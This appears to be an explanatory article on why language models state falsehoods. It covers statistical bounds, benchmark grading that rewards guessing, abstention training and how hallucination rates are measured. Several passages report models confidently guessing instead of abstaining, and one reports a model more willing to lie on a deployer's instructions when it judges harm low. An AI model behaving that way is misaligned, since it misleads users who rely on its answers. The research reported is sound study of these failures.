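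In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, and the spelling of a word is not a rare fact. One obstacle is that the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. OpenAI's preprint concludes that the earlier model was simply worse at the task. A better model can avoid such errors without new facts, but it would need new facts to give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training text.

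### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each fact was a row of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated the facts unevenly, following a Pareto distribution whose shape they could vary, and drew 10,000 rows to train each model. Each model then generated 10,000 rows, and Miao and Kearns counted any row that did not match a true film fact as a hallucination.

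As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. If every fact is a singleton, a calibrated model should err nearly all the time, so the bound allows a 50% rate only because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, as Miao and Kearns found. The exact coefficients varied with the model and the data, so their results support the direction of the relation but not a formula for predicting error rates.

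The bound also implies that the right kind of miscalibration could reduce errors. To test this, researchers counted some training rows an extra time, which made the model overconfident about those rows. In one experiment, doing this for 312 rows, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed near its earlier level, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

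Repeating examples late helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, which benefited by 8–10% from early repetition. Repeating them at both stages helped none of the four. These models are far smaller than current assistants, and the facts came from templates, so the 40% is better treated as evidence for the mechanism than as a forecast for a commercial model. Still, the result counts against the common practice of deleting every duplicate from training data.

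Removing rare facts from the training data may reduce a model's discoveries as well as its falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects, then tested them on results that postdated the models' training. Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more singletons (facts that appear only once), in both fields and in two families of models. A discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so it has to come from the same set of unseen statements as the falsehoods.

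The original assumptions made discovery practically impossible because all unseen statements were equally likely to be true and nearly all were false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model's statements from the frontier will include, on average, one discovery for every falsehood, or one for every four falsehoods if the chance is one in five.

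### Are falsehoods inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no improvement in data or training could ever eliminate falsehoods. They use a diagonal argument, like the one Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some computable collection, in every state of training, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question has to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

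The argument is valid, but it has little to do with birthdays. It defines the truth to contradict the models' answers, whereas a person's date of birth doesn't depend on them. It also counts any output other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

Another version starts from a real problem, the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always answer it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, show that a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, one could solve the halting problem by listing the correct answers to those cases and using the model for the rest. They point out that people do ask language models such questions, for example whether a loop in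 their code will terminate.

A model that answers infinitely many questions wrongly can still make errors rarely in practice, because those questions might all be longer than any that a person will ever type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction and urges care in drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments.

The more basic reply is that a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that uses a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. On this view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and only because training makes those models calibrated.

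A system that always abstains never errs but is useless, so what matters is how much a system can answer safely. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that this amount is limited. Suppose a system receives statements of arithmetic and must say yes to every statement that the axioms prove and no to every one they refute, but may abstain on the rest. No computer program that always finishes can do this. A program could search through all possible proofs and answer when it found one, but given a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, it would search forever without answering "I don't know".

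Imamura presents this as a consequence of long-known theorems and as a limit on the worst case, from which we can't infer how often real assistants err. It also doesn't apply to every field of mathematics, since arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a procedure that settles every question.

Theoretical work on language generation has found a similar tradeoff between errors and range. In this work, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets the algorithm keep making errors forever, but limits their rate. It finds a strict hierarchy in which the allowed rate determines which collections of languages an algorithm can handle.

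Calling falsehoods "inevitable" is too strong for ordinary factual questions. A calibrated base model will produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts that are missing from its training text. A system that can decline to answer can avoid them, but it will leave more questions unanswered.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem describes a base model fitted to true text, but people mostly use post-trained assistants. Post-training replaces the cross-entropy loss with other goals, so an assistant can end up badly calibrated. The bound still holds, but with a large δ it may allow an error rate of zero. Whether the assistant abstains or guesses more confidently depends on what its developer rewards, and most benchmarks reward guessing.

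The singleton result requires the model's output to be independent of the missing answer, so it no longer applies once retrieval has put a document containing that answer into the context. If the search finds nothing, the result applies as before. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the user's question already contains all the information needed.

The proof assumes that training text contains no falsehoods, but real training text does. OpenAI's preprint argues that this should lead to even more errors, but does not treat the case formally. It also handles open-ended answers rather crudely, counting a biography with one wrong date and a biography that is wrong throughout as one error each.

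### What a lower temperature can do

The theorem concerns the distribution that training produces, but a user or developer can sharpen that distribution afterwards by lowering the temperature. Mohsin and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which low temperatures give accurate but repetitive text and high temperatures give more variety and more errors. How much a lower temperature improves accuracy depends on how the model has divided its probability across possible outputs.

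Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and is calibrated, meaning that across many such questions the answers are right in those same proportions. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a correct answer with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%. At a temperature close to zero, the model always gives the most probable answer and is right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature removes the errors in which the model favoured the right answer but sampling picked another.

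Lowering the temperature can't raise accuracy above 60%, because the model has no further information about which answer is right. It doesn't help at all with the unknown birthday, where 365 dates are equally likely. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of being right whether it picks a new date on each run or repeats the same one. Repeating the date also hides the fact that it is a guess, since a user who asked three times would no longer get three different dates.

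A low temperature might also lead to more abstention, depending on how the answers are worded. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 among 365 dates. A procedure that picked the most probable whole answer would abstain, because no single date has a probability near 0.3. But a model picks one token at a time. If all the answers with dates begin with "Her birthday is", that opening has a probability of 0.7, so at a temperature near zero the model will choose it every time and then give a date.

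## Why do finished assistants guess instead of saying they do not know?

Pretraining leaves a model inclined to guess. Developers can try to correct this in post-training by rewarding "I don't know", but many finished assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues trace this largely to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention.

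### Why guessing wins under binary grading

An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so answering scores better however small p is. A random date for an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) notes that a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns an average of a quarter of a point.

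Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives one point for a correct response and nothing otherwise, whatever the test-taker believes. They assume a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of which would earn the point. The probabilities that each response is correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has some chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

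To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. They covered exam questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH), multi-step reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR), following instructions (IFEval), repairing software (SWE-bench) and real users' chats (WildBench). Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its instructions tell the grader, a language model, to give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

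Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Some users ignore low-confidence labels, and Kalai and colleagues think withholding the answer may be better in many applications.

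Some specialised tests do penalise errors. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index by Jackson and colleagues that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. OpenAI argues that adding a few such tests is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models without saying how they would score the answers. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and declined only 2.6%, but it ranks higher on accuracy alone because it got 20.6% right.

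Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. GPT-5-mini's average score is then 0.160 − 0.208L, and o4-mini's is 0.206 − 0.768L. The two are equal when

0.560 × L = 0.046, so L ≈ 0.08

and GPT-5-mini wins at any higher penalty. So anyone who thinks a false answer does even a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good should prefer GPT-5-mini. That doesn't make it a cautious model by stricter standards. At a penalty of 1 it scores −0.048, slightly worse than if it had declined every question, while o4-mini scores −0.562.

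When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy earlier had come from its abstentions. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 6, so only about one in eleven of the guesses it had been withholding was right.

The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns points, but not that developers train for those points. Ravikumar separates the rewards developers use in training from the scores people use to rank finished models. A benchmark affects training rewards only if developers train on its questions or on others with similar grading. This does happen with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to try to call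 unavailable software tools, although the training problems involved no tools. Ravikumar also cites an abstention benchmark on which models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

Leaderboards probably encourage guessing, but they don't fully determine how a company trains its models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and so had lower accuracy than its predecessor.

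### Choosing a penalty

With an error penalty of L, an answer that is correct with probability p earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is better than the zero points for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

The value t is the answering threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The penalty needed for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). One might accept a 50% threshold for expanding an acronym but want 99% for an elevator's load limit, which requires a penalty of 99. Grading the severity of each error is a separate problem.

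A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention t, answering has the higher expected score when the probability p of being correct is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scale with penalties. Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit version in their experiment because they found it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

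### Stating the penalty in the question

School exams often penalize wrong answers, and students usually know about the penalties. Developers testing language models have normally applied such penalties after the model answered, so it could not adjust. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that include the grading rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. They suggest adding these rules to popular benchmarks, so that unwarranted guesses no longer raise the scores people already watch.

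In February 2026, they tested whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". The table gives average scores for four models with and without the check. An "open" question states the scoring rule and a "closed" one doesn't.

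| Model | Consistency check | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
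| | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score on closed questions with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the two closed columns, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4.

With open questions, the check raised every score at every penalty, but the procedure was different at L = 0. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain at L = 0 therefore shows that choosing between two attempts helps accuracy a little, not that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

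Stating the penalty also helped without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though each question included the score for abstaining. Each model would have scored higher by declining all 4,326 questions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

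They also point out that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The building manager who wants a load limit doesn't add that an error loses nine points. A closed question resembles real use more closely, and if its penalty suited the subject, it could test whether a model recognises for itself that an error would be serious. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses closed questions to test commercial systems that answer from a set of documents. It deducts four points for each error, which implies a threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the products. The test therefore measures how cautious each product is as sold rather than how well it follows scoring instructions.

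### Do models apply the threshold they are given?

A model that abstains more under an open rubric may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may only be responding to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to distinguish these explanations in small open models, mainly twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

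Without the extra line, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of the chance of being right could explain. In the worst case, one model did this on 40% of its questions.

To test whether the models simply lacked a good estimate to compare with the threshold, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 85%" and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average response was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models followed the threshold considerably better in this exercise but still barely changed their abstentions on ordinary questions.

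Moon's models are much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold, so Moon's results may not carry over to leading assistants. They still matter for benchmarks, because they show that a model can reach an abstention rate of 91% while almost ignoring the threshold. Ravikumar wants leaderboards to report abstention rates alongside accuracy, but evaluations also need to report whether abstentions rise with the penalty and whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

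Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the program asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. It released answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method worked less well when the questions used for calibration were of a different kind from those being answered. It scored worse on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, than declining every question would have, when it was calibrated on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and used a threshold of 75%.

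### Signals that come too late

Models respond weakly to stated penalties, but studies of their internal workings suggest that they have some sign of which questions they can't answer. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, which contain components called attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each component adds its output to a running total, and from the final total the model computes a score for every possible next token.

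Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used this structure to study ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before the model had written anything, they computed a margin:

Δ = highest score of any token that could begin an answer − highest score of any token that could begin an abstention

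A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models still carried information about which questions were unanswerable, since a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time.

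To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first under pressure to keep every gate open and then under pressure to close them all. They identified components as promoting abstention if their gates shut despite the pressure to stay open, and as promoting answering if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close. Typically only about 5% of a model's components fell into either group.

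The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. When a model was given an unanswerable question, the running total moved towards an answer through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up declining or wrongly answering. The components that promote abstention acted mostly after that, and their effect was often too small to reverse the total.

Strengthening those late components helped only up to a point. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified them by a factor of up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them by a factor of 1,000 left many false answers. Removing the components that promote answering made models answer more often, which complicates the idea of two opposing groups. This happened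 because those components also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small separate network did better by reading the components individually. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information that their outputs didn't fully reflect. However, the study considers guessing only on questions that have no available answer, and leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions.

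### Errors despite weight on the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied answerable questions in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a total probability of about 0.50 to first tokens that could begin one of those names, including 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St". It gave 0.312 to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. The program chose "Mos" because it always took the single most probable token.

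Yeom and colleagues count an error as a commitment failure if the model gave the possible first tokens of the right answer a combined probability of at least 0.2. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the share of errors that met this test rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest to 47% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Those figures probably overstate how often the model "had" the right answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the model got the first token right and the rest wrong, such as writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have reflected "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith", and Yeom and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish the two. Cases like the cathedral, where the first token itself was wrong, are better evidence. They made up about 3% of errors in the smallest models and 10% in the largest Llama model.

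Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, seems to make these errors more decisive. In cases like the cathedral, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in tuned Llama models. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. The larger tuned models were also right more often. The largest Llama model answered 44.7% of questions correctly, compared with 14.8% for the smallest.

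With this kind of error, a better way of choosing words might produce the right answer, so "I don't know" isn't the ideal response. Yeom and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of different names for the same thing before choosing, but they haven't yet tested this. Penalizing errors could also discourage such mistakes, but the model might then decline a question it could have answered correctly.

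### Can a model withhold an answer at all?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has no internal means of withholding output because it must always produce a next token, so what OpenAI calls guessing is the only thing it can do. In their view, a low token probability shows only that the training data contained little similar text, not that the model is ignorant. Rewarding abstention, they argue, would therefore teach a model to write "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples, but not to recognise when it lacks the facts.

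The evidence comes from a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the database doesn't support the answer. In tests on philosophers and American rivers, it let no false answers through.

The premise about tokens is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an abstention also consists of tokens. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions. The claim that nothing inside a model marks ignorance also conflicts with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues, and with the mechanism for declining unfamiliar questions that Anthropic found in Claude. Even if these signals are only statistical patterns, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply, training can connect the words "I don't know" to a pattern that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

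The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can be enough, but it doesn't show that one is necessary. A filter that releases only what an accurate database confirms will release nothing false, whatever model it's attached to. In that respect it resembles the calculator and fixed table of answers that OpenAI described to show that hallucination isn't inevitable. It also has to decline every question its database doesn't cover.

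External checks without a database are more fallible. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared a simple instruction to abstain with a program that blocked an answer if it varied between runs, changed when the question was rephrased, or shared few words with the supplied text. The test used three older OpenAI models and 50 questions. On ten questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other, the program let through seven unwarranted answers from GPT-4o because the model consistently followed one source. The instruction prevented all of these errors, but it also made GPT-4o decline one of ten answerable questions. The instruction was less reliable with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which abstained on only 62 of 100 questions in a further test without any supporting text. The program blocked all 100 of that model's answers.

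A weaker version of the structural rebuttal still holds, because a model's internal signals are imperfect and no reward can make it decline more accurately than its information allows. Some confident errors also produce internal signals much like those of correct answers. For those errors, a developer needs an outside source of facts.

### Training that rewards abstention

If incentives matter, changing the reward in training should change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models and multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that varied between runs.

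An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold for each value of r, followed by the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
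|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |

The results follow the incentive fairly closely. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model abstained at that reward.

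Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. At the highest reward, wrong answers fell to 10.3% and correct answers to 48.0%. Correct answers therefore fell almost as much (19.5 percentage points) as wrong ones (22.2). By the same calculation as for the SimpleQA models, this trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 points. A penalty that large seems easy to justify for medical questions but hard to justify for trivia.

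Granite's refusal to answer anything was close to the best it could do. It had originally got 46.8% of the questions right, well below the 65% threshold. Answering everything would have earned about −0.06 points per question, while declining everything earned 0.3. When the reward for abstaining was zero, Granite still gave a few answers, and about 70% of them were right. Keeping those and declining the rest would have earned slightly more. A reward for abstaining makes a model useful only if the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

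On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had hardly any abstentions to reward, and the trained model still never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", and then applied reinforcement learning. The untrained model, given the option to abstain, had answered 46% of the problems correctly and 54% wrongly. After both stages of training, it answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 39%.

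Moon tried to train a model with 7 billion parameters to follow whatever threshold the question stated. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. Training on four thresholds instead of two largely fixed this reversal, though Moon ran that version only once. How often both versions declined to answer also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words".

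## How often do current systems state falsehoods, and how does the setting change the rate?

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of that spread arises because testers divide the number of falsehoods by different totals. The rest depends largely on what people ask and whether the model can look things up.

### One set of answers, five rates

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, in 200 conversations of five questions each. The model gets 700 right and 90 wrong, and declines the other 210. Its 790 answers contain 6,000 separate claims, of which 120 are false. There are more false claims than wrong answers because some wrong answers contain more than one. The wrong answers occur in 70 of the conversations.

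| What the tester divides by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Attempted questions | 90 / 790 | 11.4% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 90 / 300 | 30% |
| Single claims | 120 / 6,000 | 2% |
| Whole conversations | 70 / 200 | 35% |

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know the share of attempted questions that the system answers falsely, while a company estimating how many of its customers will see at least one falsehood needs the share of conversations that contain one.

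The 30% is the easiest to misread. It is the share of the model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part, so it measures how readily the model guesses. It can rise when a model improves. If the next version learns the answers to 150 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes, it still makes 90 errors but has only 150 failures, so this rate doubles to 60%. Meanwhile, the error rate for attempted questions falls to 9.6%.

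Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this denominator for a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. With i incorrect answers, p partially correct ones and a abstentions,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention. The models have no search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

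GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% on this test, against 26% for the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%. That means GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Haiku to about 22%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but it could also answer fewer questions correctly, so the answers it did give were about as unreliable as GPT-5's. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 56% of GPT-5's attempts were wrong, and about 58% of Haiku's.

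### The 22% to 94% range

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives a widely repeated range of hallucination rates, from 22% to 94% for 26 models on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Grok 4.20 Beta had the lowest rate, followed by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 92%, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reached 94%. This means that when gpt-oss-20B failed to get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer, not that 94% of what it writes is false.

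The summary at the front of the Index's chapter can be misread in another way, because it places the 22% to 94% range under a heading about knowledge and belief, next to results from an unrelated test called KaBLE. KaBLE uses 13,000 questions to test whether a model can distinguish what someone knows from what someone merely believes. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for true beliefs but 64.4% for false beliefs that the user expressed in the first person. An article from the United Nations University then presented the 22% to 94% range as KaBLE results.

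The same chapter gives rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for 15 models that summarised news articles on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Each model receives the source text, and the test checks its summary for material the model added. Stanford HAI cautions that the two scales are not directly comparable.

Question selection widens the gap further. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Their rates therefore apply to questions near the limit of what models know, and most everyday questions aren't that hard.

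### Figures for current models

In October 2026, the company Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience benchmark with a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 13% of the questions it attempts and roughly 57% of those it doesn't answer correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the last percentage could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

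Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, though its hallucination rate of only 4% makes it seem much more reliable. Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores at different effort settings, the lowest of them 64, so Gemini's net score can be at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means Gemini answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of them.

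The error penalty from the previous section gives a way to compare them. If each wrong answer loses L points, Fable 5.2 scores about 79 − 12L, and Gemini scores about 65.4 − 1.4L on the most favourable assumption about its accuracy. Gemini scores higher only when L is above about 1.3, and that threshold rises if its accuracy is lower. A user would probably prefer Fable 5.2 for looking up an acronym and Gemini for looking up a load limit.

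A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, came first for accuracy in the original benchmark but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which reproduces part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a set of hard questions written by people. Without search, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. The error rate again depends on the denominator, since the wrong answers make up 31% of the questions the model attempted and 68% of those it failed to get right.

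A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic found that without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, for a slightly lower net score. It is also more willing to lie on a deployer's standing instructions if it judges the harm to be low. In testing Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

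OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from December 2025, show how far two rates for one model can differ. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of its claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and another AI model with web access did the grading. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each claim is false with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of n claims contains a falsehood is

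1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.8%, this reaches 5.8% at about seven claims. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster and the 5.8% figure counts only major errors.

Even the ranking of models can change with the test. In figures that Aigazine reports, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with major errors in 8.8% of responses compared with 7.3%. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, cites another set of OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.1 did better, at 12.7% compared with 16.8%. GPT-5.2 was best in both sets, at 5.8% and 10.9%.

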